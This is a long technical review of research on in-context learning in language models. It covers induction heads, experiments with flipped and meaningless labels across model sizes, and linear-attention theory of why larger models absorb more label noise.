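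An induction head relies on a head in an earlier layer to record which token came before each one, so a standard transformer needs at least two layers to form an induction head. One-layer models never developed them, and their scores stayed low. In larger models, the heads formed during the same short stretch of training as the score jumped. Disabling them in small models greatly reduced the score. Olsson and colleagues didn't run that test on their large models and describe their evidence there as correlational.

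"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in models of every size. Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model it studied did more than copy exact tokens. For example, one helped translate between English, French and German. If the proposal were right, a model's copying score and its ability to learn from demonstrations should depend on the same heads.

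### Yin and Steinhardt's objection

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads by disabling heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The output of a function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task that the demonstrations illustrate.

To find induction heads, they fed each model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again, and measured how strongly each head attended to the token that induction would predict. Finding function-vector heads took three steps:

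1. They gave the model prompts with ten correct demonstrations of a task, such as naming the capital of a country, and averaged each head's output.
2. They shuffled the answers among the demonstrations, so that the prompt no longer showed the task properly.
3. They inserted one head's average output from step 1 and recorded how much more probable the right answer became.

A head that scores highly in step 3 can restore information about the task that the shuffled prompt lacks. Yin and Steinhardt took the top 2% of heads of each type. The two groups didn't overlap in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the rest. But heads that scored highly on one test also tended to score well above average on the other.

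Yin and Steinhardt disabled between 1% and 20% of the heads by replacing their output with its average, then measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. Disabling induction heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads, as earlier researchers had found. But when they spared the top function-vector heads, disabling induction heads was no worse than disabling random ones in models with more than a billion parameters. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

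In models with more than 345 million parameters, by contrast, the fall in loss between the 50th and 500th token depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads. This score and few-shot accuracy therefore rely on partly different mechanisms, and one predicts the other poorly.

In the 70-million-parameter model, induction heads and function-vector heads mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy. As models grew, function-vector heads became increasingly more important than induction heads. But the difference between the two types on the token score shrank in larger models, so they aren't equally distinct in every model. Olsson and colleagues' strongest evidence came from the smallest models, where Yin and Steinhardt's objection is weakest.

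Yin and Steinhardt disabled heads and measured accuracy with the number of demonstrations fixed at ten. That accuracy includes whatever the model could do without any demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that function-vector heads make large models learn more from each one. A head could be vital for performing a task without affecting how much each added demonstration improves accuracy.

Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same text, but ignored one model's errors on tokens that repeated an earlier sequence. This removed most of the training signal for copying, and that model was 66% less accurate than the other at continuing repeated random sequences.

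The modified model still learned to do tasks from demonstrations, at about the same point in training as the ordinary model. With prompts that never contained the right answer, it was more accurate than the ordinary model on 26 of 28 tasks. Yet its token score got worse during training. When Sahin and colleagues restricted the score to tokens that copying couldn't predict, the sudden jump disappeared and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. This is stronger evidence that the usual score mainly reflects copying than the evidence from disabling heads in a finished model. Both models were the same size, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether the restricted score would grow with the number of parameters.

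### How much of the conflict remains

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two measurements start at different points. In the symbol task, the instruction and first demonstration take up fewer than 50 tokens, so anything a model learns from them comes before the point where Olsson and colleagues' score starts. The 175B model's lead over the 13B on that task grew from 7 points with no demonstrations to 39 with one, and was only 40 with 100. So in both studies, the larger model pulls ahead early.

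Larger GPT-3 models kept gaining more after the first demonstration, so timing alone can't explain the rest. Averaged over the 41 tasks, going from one demonstration to several raised accuracy by 6.3 points for the 175B model, 2.9 for the 13B and 1.6 for the 1.3B. A token score that is constant across model sizes is compatible with this if most of the later improvement on ordinary text comes from repeated words and phrases, as the experiments on copying suggest. The constant score would then be weak evidence against larger models being better at learning tasks.

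On Banking77, the first 77 demonstrations almost closed the gap between the two Llama models, whereas on symbol removal the first demonstration opened a gap between the larger and smaller GPT-3 models. This is probably because Llama 8B mainly lacked the form of the answer, while the small GPT-3 models may have lacked the skill itself. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases, so later researchers changed the labels in the demonstrations.

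## Experiments with flipped, random and meaningless labels

A model given correct demonstrations can reach the right answer in two ways. It can learn from them which inputs go with which labels, or it can recognize from the word "positive" that the task is to judge sentiment and rely on what it already knew. A model's prior expectation of what a label means is its semantic prior. When the labels are correct, the prior and the demonstrations lead to the same answer, so accuracy can't show which one the model used. Experiments that change the labels can distinguish between the two.

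Suppose a prompt contains a positive review ("A warm, funny film") and a negative one ("Two hours of my life, gone"), and the model must then label a third, "I loved every minute".

| Labels in the prompt | Good review | Bad review | Answer that fits the demonstrations | Answer that fits the prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | positive | positive |
| Flipped | negative | positive | negative | positive |
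| Random | negative | negative | none | positive |
| Meaningless | foo | bar | foo | none |

In the random version, a coin toss decides each label, so the model can't learn the task from the pairs and can only rely on its prior. In the meaningless version, the prior doesn't help, and the model has to learn from the pairs which label to give.

### Flipping every label

Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues ran such tests at Google for *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (2023). They used seven classification tasks, including classifying sentiment, detecting hate speech and judging whether two questions are duplicates. They tested five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, InstructGPT and Codex, and Google's PaLM and Flan-PaLM. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations per class.

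On the six two-class tasks, Wei and colleagues flipped a growing share of the labels in the prompt but kept scoring answers against the true ones. A model that follows flipped labels should fall below 50%. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, an InstructGPT model, fell from 90.3% with no labels flipped to 22.5% with all of them flipped. (If it had reversed every answer, it would have scored 9.7%.) The accuracy of small models barely changed, and often stayed above 50% even with all the labels flipped. They conclude that the ability to override a semantic prior emerges with scale.

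Wei and colleagues provide limited evidence about the effect of parameter count. OpenAI never published the size of text-davinci-002. With flipped labels, the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, fell only to the level of guessing. Wei and colleagues group it with the "small" models because it behaves like them, which comes close to assuming their conclusion. PaLM allows a cleaner comparison because its versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters share their training data. The lowest PaLM score with all labels flipped was 31%.

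The exception was SUBJ, a task that asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, where models of every size followed the flipped labels. Wei and colleagues don't know why. Perhaps models have only weak prior associations with those two labels, and so have little to override.

### "Foo" and "bar"

A model can fail the flipped test because it didn't learn the pairs or because its prior about the labels was too strong. Replacing the labels with "foo" and "bar" removes that prior, so the test measures whether the model can learn the pairs. With these labels, the InstructGPT model text-curie-001 classified 94% of movie reviews correctly, but its accuracy was 74 percentage points lower when it had to produce flipped labels for the same kind of reviews. It could evidently learn from the pairs, but the usual meaning of the labels had a stronger effect on its answers. Failing the flipped test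 is therefore poor evidence that a model can't learn from examples.

Large models lost less accuracy than small ones when the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar" replaced real words. They also gained more from added demonstrations, up to 32 per class, in all three model families that Wei and colleagues tested this way. On RTE, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, PaLM-8B and PaLM-62B scored close to chance with eight demonstrations per class, while PaLM-540B scored well above it. On easier tasks such as sentiment classification, even small models beat chance after a few demonstrations.

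Small models may also have learned something narrower than what the labels mean. The smallest InstructGPT model, text-ada-001, scored 80% when the demonstrations and test reviews came from the same collection. When they came from two different collections of movie reviews, it scored 54% or 44%, depending on which collection supplied the demonstrations. The much larger text-davinci-001 stayed at 92% or 93%. If the small model had learned that "foo" means a bad review, it should also have correctly labeled bad reviews from the other collection.

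### Task recognition and task learning

In *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) called the two ways of using demonstrations "task recognition" and "task learning". Task recognition means using demonstrations to identify a task the model already knows, and task learning means using them to learn a new link between inputs and labels.

Their formal definition depends on pairing. Take a prompt with inputs x₁ to x_K and labels y₁ to y_K, followed by a new input x. A model relies on task recognition alone if

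p(y | x, the pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (x_K, y_K)) = p(y | x, the inputs x₁, …, x_K, the labels y₁, …, y_K).

The right-hand side contains the same inputs and labels but not how they are paired. Shuffling the labels among the demonstrations would not change such a model's predictions.

Pan and colleagues measured both abilities on 16 classification datasets, using up to 32 demonstrations in total. Their models were GPT-3 (350 million to 175 billion parameters), Meta's first Llama (7 to 65 billion) and Meta's older OPT (350 million to 66 billion). They tested recognition with random labels. To test task learning, they used numbers, letters or symbols as labels and removed any wording that hinted at the task. They also randomly reassigned these labels to the classes for every test question, because even "0" is associated with "negative" in ordinary text.

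Accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as models grew and as demonstrations were added. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat guessing by about ten points with eight such demonstrations. With abstract labels, accuracy rose with model size. It also rose with the number of demonstrations in large models, but barely changed in small ones. With 16 or more demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models did as well with abstract labels as with the true ones, though the largest Llama model did not. Accuracy with abstract labels rose less steeply on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

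These results suggest why a larger model might gain more from the same prompt. Once a model has recognized a task, another example adds little to recognition, but its input-label pair can still help the model learn the task. If models of all sizes recognize tasks about equally well but only large ones learn much from the pairs, every learning curve should rise at first and only the large models' curves should keep rising. Llama 8B and 70B fit this pattern on Banking77, with up to 3,850 demonstrations. They were almost level after the first 77, and then the 70B model performed better.

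The two research groups disagree about the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, though. Wei and colleagues found that on many tasks it lost more accuracy than smaller GPT-3 models when the labels were "foo" and "bar". Pan and colleagues found that abstract labels did not reduce its accuracy. The two papers used different tasks, templates and labels, and these differences evidently affected the results for this model more than the general effect of model size did.

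### Does a meaningless label force a model to learn?

A model could pass the "foo" and "bar" test with little new learning. It might infer from the movie reviews that the task is sentiment classification, and need the pairs only to determine which symbol stands for "positive". Pan and colleagues concede that this could count as "an advanced form of 'task recognition'". A larger model might then do better only because it interprets reviews more accurately.

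In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) kept the labels but replaced some of the words in the inputs with unrelated ones. For example, "love" might become "today" throughout the prompt. A model can in principle work out a consistent substitution. In a control version, they replaced each occurrence of "love" with a different random word, so there was no pattern to work out. They measured learning as the difference in accuracy between the two versions.

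With 20 demonstrations, the base version of Llama 8B scored 72.3% on Amazon reviews with the consistent substitution and 64.7% with the random one. The difference grew from 4.7 points with 5 demonstrations to 10.1 with 50, so the model was learning from them. Llama 70B was more accurate with both substitutions, but the difference between them was no larger than for the 8B, so by this measure the larger model learned no more.

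The test could easily miss a modest advantage for the larger model, because the 8B model's difference at 20 demonstrations was only 1.8 to 4.8 points on the other three datasets. But an overlooked result from Wei and colleagues is consistent with its result. They gave models lists of whole numbers labeled by whether a weighted sum exceeded a hidden threshold, a task with no words to understand. PaLM models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters did about equally well on lists of up to eight numbers, the longest that PaLM received. (In the Codex family, the largest model was clearly better, but its size is unknown.) So some of the large models' advantage with meaningless labels probably comes from what they already know about the inputs.

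### Random labels and larger models

The flat curve for random labels is also hard to interpret. A model can still recognize the task from examples with random labels, but the wrong labels should hurt its accuracy if it learns which label goes with which input. If larger models are better at recognizing the task but also learn more from the wrong labels, the two effects could cancel out and leave the curve flat.

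Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found evidence of such harm. They tested Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon models with every number of examples from zero up to the most that fit in the context window, and recorded both whether a model chose the right label and how much probability it gave that label. Measuring probability can show harm that accuracy misses, because a model whose confidence in the right answer drops from 95% to 60% still gets the question right.

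With the longest prompts, random labels reduced the log-probability of the right label in nearly every case where a model had learned the task from correct labels. On five tasks that involve classifying a single text, the average reduction was 0.42 nats for Llama 2 7B, 0.51 for 13B and 0.55 for 70B. The right label was therefore about a third less probable for the 7B model and two fifths less for the 70B. For Falcon, the reduction was 0.20 nats at 7 billion parameters and 0.42 at 40 billion.

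The single-text tasks give the fairer comparison, and on them the effect of size within Llama 2 is modest. The gap between sizes looks larger on four tasks that involve comparing two sentences, for instance 0.03 nats for Llama 2 7B against 0.29 for 70B at spotting equivalent medical questions. But the smaller models struggled to beat guessing on those tasks even with correct labels, so they had little performance to lose when the labels were changed.

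Kossen and colleagues explain why an influential 2022 experiment by Min and colleagues found that random labels "barely" hurt performance. The experiment used 16 demonstrations, and random labels do more damage in longer prompts. All but one of the models tested had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and the experiment measured only whether answers were right.

Another task, which no model could have seen in training, used private messages between two of the paper's authors. The model had to use the demonstrations to identify who had written a new message. Llama 2 models did significantly better than guessing, and larger ones did better than smaller ones. This is good evidence for task learning because the task needs no artificial labels or scrambled words. However, larger models' better grasp of style could explain part of their advantage.

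### Small models that follow flipped labels

By 2025, models far smaller than PaLM-540B were following flipped labels. The best data come from *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025), although that paper draws the opposite conclusion. Krishna Kumar tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters and found that their "semantic override rate" was exactly zero. But that rate counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible on a two-class task, so it would be zero for any model.

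The accuracies in the paper's appendix are more useful. Averaging them over its five two-class tasks, with eight demonstrations, gives the following results:

| Model | Correct labels | Flipped labels | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, instruction-tuned | 74% | 53% | 21 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 81% | 71% | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B, instruction-tuned | 85% | 60% | 25 |
| Llama 8B, base | 82% | 46% | 36 |
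| Llama 8B, instruction-tuned | 79% | 53% | 26 |

On movie reviews, the base Llama 8B's accuracy with flipped labels was 78.5% after one demonstration, 83.4% after two, 66.4% after four and 37.4% after eight. It was still dropping steeply at eight, where the experiment stopped. In 2022 and 2023, PaLM-8B did not follow the flipped labels even with four times as many demonstrations. The two models have about the same number of parameters, so size doesn't explain the difference.

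Size also doesn't predict the outcome within Google's Gemma 3 family. The examples moved the 4B model away from its prior much less than they moved the 1B or the 12B.

Other small models have also followed flipped labels in some conditions. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) found that models with as few as 1.2 billion parameters learned flipped labels on tasks whose answer depends on the text itself, and some improved further with more demonstrations. *From Introspection to Best Practices* (2024) tested models that handle images and text. Small models ignored eight flipped demonstrations at first, but followed them when the researchers chose demonstrations worded like the question. GPT-4o, a much larger model, didn't give flipped answers. Choosing similar demonstrations also helped Llama 8B more than anything else did on Banking77, so the relevance of the examples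 may matter as much as which model receives them.

Small models don't ignore labels in general, either. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters on prompts with eight demonstrations that all had the same label, such as "cat". When the next description fitted a dog, none of the models chose "dog" over "cat" more than 12% of the time. When the labels were five nonsense words shuffled among the demonstrations, the four models tested put 42% to 67% of their probability on those words and under 0.2% on "dog". They had adopted the list of permitted answers even though the demonstrations didn't pair descriptions with labels in any usable way. By Pan and colleagues' definition this is task recognition, though it overrides what the model knows.

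Liu reports that the effect is strongest in the largest model, Qwen3-8B, which lost 86 percentage points of accuracy, while models of about a billion parameters lost 56 or fewer. Nearly all the models ended at zero accuracy, and Qwen3-8B lost more because it had started at 86% with balanced labels, while the small models had started at little more than 50%.

### Four sizes of one model family

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, provide the cleanest modern replication of the flipped-label experiments. They tested base versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models on two-class tasks with 12 demonstrations, whose labels, such as "animal" and "food", were either correct or swapped. They measured the margin, which is the log-probability of the label consistent with the demonstrations minus that of the other label. A positive margin means that the model follows the demonstrations.

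They split the margin into a part R that follows the demonstrations and a part P that follows the meaning of the words. With correct labels the two add up, and with flipped labels they oppose each other:

margin (correct) = R + P  
margin (flipped) = R − P

Half the sum of the two margins therefore gives R, and half the difference gives P.

| Parameters | Margin, correct labels | Margin, flipped labels | R | P |
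|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

P and R both grow with model size, but R grows faster. P falls from 1.03 times R in the smallest model, where the two almost balance, to 0.73 times R in the largest. Greater confidence about everything could explain why both grow, but not why R grows faster. The larger model has a stronger prior and still follows the demonstrations more, as Wei and colleagues had found.

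Gao and Gao also looked for the attention heads responsible. When the model reaches the question, "reader" heads attend to demonstrations of the same class and copy their labels. Other heads suppress the label that the word's meaning favors. The combined effect of each group grew with model size. But every prompt had 12 demonstrations, so the experiment shows how strongly a model follows a given prompt rather than how much it gains from each added example.

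*Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to distrust any comparison between two finished models. The study followed OLMo 3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion) through training, testing saved copies on eight flipped-label datasets with 24 to 100 demonstrations. Larger models followed flipped labels more often, but the ability came and went, sometimes between neighboring copies, while accuracy with correct labels stayed steady. In a related test, where the answers in the prompt happened to count upwards, OLMo 3 32B went from 81% after 2.17 trillion training tokens to 0% after 2.19 trillion and back to 81.7% after 2.21 trillion.

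A researcher who compares one small and one large model therefore measures each at a single point in training, even though results fluctuate as training proceeds. Averaging over prompts doesn't remove this fluctuation. The large models' advantage also disappeared when Wen and colleagues compared models at the same total amount of training computation. A large model uses more computation per token, so at equal computation it has been trained on less text. Its advantage at the end of training may come as much from the extra computation as from its size.

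### What instruction tuning changes

Flan-PaLM is PaLM after instruction tuning, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that training. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, Flan-PaLM-8B beat PaLM-8B by 9.6 points on average and nearly matched PaLM-62B. Wei and colleagues found that the effect varied by task, with a gain of 28 points on movie reviews and a loss of 23 on SUBJ.

With flipped labels, the advantage reversed. Even with every label flipped, no Flan-PaLM model's accuracy fell below chance, whereas PaLM's fell to 31%. Wei and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning strengthens both the learning of pairs and the semantic prior, but strengthens the prior more. Instruction tuning uses labels with their ordinary meanings, so it plausibly reinforces those meanings.

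Later results support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The instruction-tuned Llama 8B in Krishna Kumar's experiment resisted flipped labels more than the base version on four of the five two-class tasks. But Gao and Gao found that tuning Qwen3-4B multiplied both parts of the margin by about 2.5, from 2.87 to 7.30 for the demonstrations and from 2.52 to 6.75 for word meaning. Their ratio hardly changed, and the tuned model followed flipped labels slightly more strongly than the base model. Fang and colleagues, whose measure doesn't change what the labels mean, found about the same amount of learning in the base and tuned versions of Llama 8B. The model that followed flipped labels most closely in 2023, text-davinci-002, was also instruction-tuned.

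Tuning can change a small model's score as much as a large increase in size can, but whether the score rises or falls depends on the labels and how the model is tuned. The labels in Banking77 are meaningful phrases, so both a better grasp of the example pairs in the prompt and a stronger prior should help. The tuned Llama 8B beat the base version by a wide margin on this dataset.

### From 32 demonstrations to thousands

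None of these experiments reaches the many-shot range. Wei and colleagues stopped at 32 demonstrations per class, Pan and colleagues at 32 in total, and Wen and colleagues at 100. Most of the tasks have two classes, so even a short prompt shows each label many times, which isn't true of Banking77.

If large models are better at task learning, their lead over small models should keep growing as the number of input-label pairs in the prompt increases. If small models are instead held back mainly by their priors, the lead should shrink, because the priors stay the same while the evidence against them grows.

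The second prediction has some support. Llama 8B needed only eight demonstrations to go from ignoring flipped labels to mostly following them. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) found that a model did flip its labels for financial news, though it needed substantially more demonstrations to do so than to adopt a persona. Agarwal and colleagues also showed that many-shot prompting can overcome biases from training. But Kossen and colleagues found that performance on flipped labels levelled off before models fully adopted them, and additional instructions didn't fix this. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) reports that prompting alone "struggles severely" when "yes" and "no" are swapped in a reasoning task about whether a series of steps leads back to the start.

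Task learning can also hurt a large model, because one that learns more from correctly labeled examples is likely to learn more from mislabeled ones too. The experiments with random labels suggest this, and a mathematical model of noise predicts it. Long prompts drawn from a dataset like Banking77 contain hundreds of suspect labels.

Yen and colleagues' comparison of the Llama models on very long prompts, with numbers as labels, comes closest to a direct test. Llama 8B scored slightly higher than the 70B model of the same release, which should have been far ahead if its advantage in task learning grew steadily with the number of demonstrations. Llama 70B has trouble with prompts of that length for other reasons, so the result doesn't refute the idea that larger models learn more from each pair. It does show that an advantage measured with 32 demonstrations can disappear with thousands.

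## A mathematical model of why larger models pick up more noise

In a small sample of demonstrations, features unrelated to the label will correlate with it by chance. A model that learns more from each demonstration might pick up more of these chance correlations, just as it seems to learn more from wrong labels. In *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?*, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2024) worked out when this happens for two artificial networks simple enough to solve exactly. In the main network, a larger model captures more of the real pattern and also more of the noise, and the number of demonstrations determines which effect is larger.

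### A network that learns weighted sums

The task is linear regression. Each input x is a list of d numbers, and the output y is a weighted sum of them. For example, x might list a house's floor area, number of rooms and age, and y might be its price. The weights change from prompt to prompt, as they would from city to city, so the model has to work them out from the demonstrations.

The network has a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention whose weights don't have to add up to one. Given M demonstrations, it predicts the output for a new input x as

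ŷ = (average of yᵢxᵢ over the M demonstrations)ᵀ U x.

The average measures how strongly each feature correlates with the output. The matrix U, which is set during training and can't be changed by the prompt, converts these correlations into estimated weights and applies them to the new input.

Floor area and number of rooms tend to rise together, so houses differ mostly along one combination of the two, roughly how big the house is. Such a combination is called a feature direction, and its strength λ is the variance of the inputs along it. A list of d numbers has d uncorrelated feature directions, some strong and some weak. Shi and colleagues measure the size of this model by the rank of U, which is the number of independent directions U keeps. With a rank of 2, U reduces every house to two numbers, however long the description.

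### Why a small model keeps the strongest directions

During training, every prompt contains N demonstrations with exact labels. Shi and colleagues prove that the best U of rank r multiplies direction i by

vᵢ = N / ((N + 1)λᵢ + λ₁ + … + λ_d)

if it is one of the r strongest, and by zero otherwise (their Theorem 4.1). When N is large, vᵢ is close to 1/λᵢ. That is the right factor, because the average of yᵢxᵢ along a direction is about λᵢ times the weight the model is looking for.

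Dropping a direction of strength λ raises the training error in proportion to λ²/((1 + 1/N)λ + (λ₁ + … + λ_d)/N), which grows with λ. The weights of the training tasks don't favor any direction, so a stronger direction accounts for more of the output on average. A model with room for r directions therefore does best with the r strongest, and a larger model keeps those and adds weaker ones.

### Missed signal against noise

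Now give the trained model a prompt with M demonstrations whose labels contain random errors. The signal in a direction is the part of the output's variance that comes from it, and the model covers the signal in its r directions and misses the rest. If the training prompts were long, the average squared error is approximately

missed signal + (1/M) × [(r + 1) × covered signal + r × missed signal + r × label noise],

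where label noise is the variance of the label errors.

The first term stays the same however many demonstrations the prompt contains, because the model can't learn about a direction that U blocks. The bracket is the error from estimating r weights from a finite sample. Label errors disturb each estimate, and so do chance correlations between directions, which Shi and colleagues call input noise. The missed signal also disturbs the estimates, because it changes the outputs in ways the model can't represent. All three effects shrink as 1/M.

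Suppose the total signal is 1. The small model has r = 2 and covers 0.9 of the signal, missing 0.1. The large model has r = 10 and covers all of it. With label noise of 0.5, the small model's error is 0.1 + (2.7 + 0.2 + 1)/M = 0.1 + 3.9/M, and the large model's is (11 + 5)/M = 16/M.

| Demonstrations | Error of small model | Error of large model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
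| 121 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 400 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

The small model wins below 121 demonstrations and the large one above. With 16 demonstrations, the large model does no better than a program that always answers zero, whose error would also be 1. (Squared error is a harsh measure here. A prediction with the right sign but twice the right size counts as badly as a zero, though it would be correct in a two-way classification.)

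Setting the two errors equal shows what moves the crossing point. For a total signal of 1 and a large model that misses none of it, the curves cross at

M = 1 + (extra directions) × (1 + label noise) / (signal the small model misses).

If every label were correct, the crossing in the example would only move from 121 to 81. Most of the large model's disadvantage therefore comes from estimating more weights from the same sample, which it has to do even without labelling mistakes. The crossing depends much more on how much signal the small model misses. If the small model missed 0.01 instead of 0.1, it would stay ahead until M reached 1,201.

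If the small model missed nothing, it would stay ahead with any number of demonstrations. Shi and colleagues prove this case separately (Theorem 4.3). The large model's extra error is then about (extra directions) × (signal + label noise) / M. In the example, the errors become 4/M for the small model and 16/M for the large one, so the gap falls from 0.75 with 16 demonstrations to 0.012 with 1,000. The large model would seem to catch up on a plot, but it would still need four times as many demonstrations to reach any given error.

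### The wrong order for Llama

A larger model might be more sensitive to noise because each unit of label noise adds r/M to the error, which is five times as much for the large model in the example as for the small one. The same term explains how a gap between two sizes can fade as demonstrations accumulate.

But under the formula, the small model has to lead early. On Banking77, Llama 70B instead led through most of the experiment and got worse only with the longest prompt. The formula also can't produce such a decline. The number of demonstrations, M, appears only as a divisor, so adding demonstrations with the same rate of label errors always reduces the error, whatever the rank.

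### The same trade-off with attention heads

The second network has two layers, and its size is its number of attention heads. Each input has hidden features that are either +1 or −1, and the label is the product of two of them. Most training tasks use a pair from a small group of important features. Shi and colleagues prove that the heads of the best small model are then a subset of the best large model's heads. The small model handles only the important features, while the large one handles them all. On a task that uses important features, both pick up the signal, but the large model picks up more noise, in proportion to its number of heads. For example, if two of eight features are important, the small model has four heads and the large one has eight, so the small model picks up half as much noise. The proof requires the other tasks to be rare in training, less than 3.5% of the total in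 this example.

### Tests on Llama models

To see whether real models behave this way, Shi and colleagues repeated the flipped-label experiment on Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They used five two-class tasks and 16 demonstrations, and averaged accuracy over 1,000 test prompts and five random seeds. With correct labels, larger models were more accurate. As the share of flipped labels rose, small models' accuracy stayed flat and seldom fell below chance, while large models' accuracy dropped. The base models showed this pattern at least as strongly as the instruction-tuned chat versions.

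The results agree with the earlier flipped-label findings but support the theory less than they seem to. Shi and colleagues treat a higher share of flipped labels as more label noise, but flipping every label adds no randomness. It produces a consistent task whose weights have the opposite sign, and in the theory both models would learn that task. Given enough demonstrations, the errors in the worked example would approach 4.0 for the large model and 3.7 for the small one, so the small model would follow the flipped labels almost as fully as the large one. The small Llama models instead kept to the label meanings they had already learned. The regression network has no comparable default, because the weights in its training tasks average zero.

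The accuracies with correct labels are also hard to explain with the theory. According to the formula, a larger model can do better than a smaller one with 16 demonstrations only if it covers fewer than 15 extra directions. A 70-billion-parameter model presumably covers far more than 15 directions that a 3-billion-parameter model doesn't, so its lead more likely comes from prior knowledge, which the formula leaves out. The experiment also didn't test the theory's most distinctive prediction, how the gap changes with M, because every prompt had 16 demonstrations.

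In a smaller experiment on attention itself, Shi and colleagues took labelled sentences from movie reviews, added an irrelevant sentence from a set of mathematics problems, and measured how strongly the final layer connected the label with each sentence. Over 100 prompts, Llama 2 13B attended mainly to the review, while Llama 2 70B attended to both. This is closer to the theory's claim that large models cover more features. However, the experiment compares only two models, and attention in one layer needn't affect the answer. They report no accuracy for these prompts, so we can't tell whether the irrelevant sentence made the 70B model's answers worse.

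### The large model needs the wrong training to lose

The large model in the worked example does badly with 16 demonstrations because it was trained on long prompts with clean labels. It learned to give full weight to every direction, which suits long prompts but works poorly when the prompt is short and noisy.

Li, Rawat and Oymak (2024), in *Fine-grained Analysis of In-context Linear Estimation*, solved the same kind of network for training and test prompts that match in length and noise. With n demonstrations per prompt, the lowest error a rank-r model can reach is

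T − [sum over the r strongest directions of nλᵢ² / ((n + 1)λᵢ + T)],

where T is the total signal plus the label noise. Every added direction subtracts something positive, so a larger model is never worse. When they trained networks of rank 1, 5, 10 and 20 on inputs with 20 numbers, the errors matched the formula.

Applied to the worked example, this reverses the result. Suppose the two strong directions have strength 0.45 each and the eight weak ones share the remaining 0.1 equally. These are the errors with 16 demonstrations, averaged over tasks and leaving out the noise in the new label itself:

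| Training prompts | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Long, clean labels | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| 16 demonstrations, noisy labels | 0.29 | 0.28 |

After matched training, the large model gives the strong directions about 79% of their full weight and the weak ones about 12%. The extra directions barely improve its performance, but they no longer reduce it.

Prompt length matters for such networks even without a limit on rank. *How Many Pretraining Tasks Are Needed for In-Context Learning of Linear Regression?* (2023) proves that a one-layer model performs about as well as well-tuned ridge regression, a standard method, when training and test prompts have similar lengths, and worse when they don't. Size can also be measured by the number of heads. *How Transformers Utilize Multi-Head Attention in In-Context Learning?* (2024) reports an experiment with a separate model for each noise level.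 All the models had the same number of parameters, but in most cases those with one head had higher error than those with four or eight, even with noisy labels.

Shi and colleagues describe the condition for their result differently, writing that the large model is less robust only if there is noise both in pretraining and in the prompt. They use "pretraining noise" to mean features that the model learned but the test task doesn't need. Their formula implies a further condition, that the model has failed to learn how far to trust those features in a short prompt. Language models train on documents of every length, including documents with mistakes, so they have had the chance to learn this.

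Other simplifications limit how well the theory applies to Llama. Real models have dozens of layers with nonlinear steps between them, and larger ones differ from smaller ones in depth, width and stored knowledge as well as in the rank of their attention matrices. The proofs describe the best possible network of each size, which training may not find. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't easily extend to real transformers.

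### Later theories that favor larger models

Two years later, a theory with almost the same measure of size reached the opposite conclusion. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, measure size by m, the length of the vectors that an attention head compares, which is also the highest rank the head's matrix can have. They ask how much worse a model can get if someone shifts the test tasks by up to a distance ρ from the expected ones. Their bound on the worst case is

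ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√M + a term that shrinks as 1/M,

where C₁ and C₂ don't depend on ρ, m or M. They conclude that the largest tolerable shift grows with √m, so a head four times as large tolerates twice the shift.

The two conclusions are compatible because one concerns random errors in the prompt, which hurt the large model more, and the other concerns unfamiliar tasks, which hurt the small model more. In Shi and colleagues' formula, a task that shifts toward weak directions increases the signal the small model misses. If that missed signal rises from 0.1 to 0.5 in the worked example, the crossing point falls from 121 demonstrations to 25.

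The argument for √m is shaky, though. Zhang and colleagues start from the claim that their one-layer network carries out ridge regression, which requires inverting a matrix computed from the demonstrations. Li, Rawat and Oymak prove that the best such network instead uses a fixed matrix to take a single step of gradient descent, a method that improves an estimate bit by bit. Zhang and colleagues checked key derivations of the bound by computer, but the part they list as checked starts after this claim. In simulations with m from 4 to 1,024, the tolerable shift grew roughly as m to the power 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5. They describe their evidence from 21 pretrained language models, none larger than 7 billion parameters, as qualitative.

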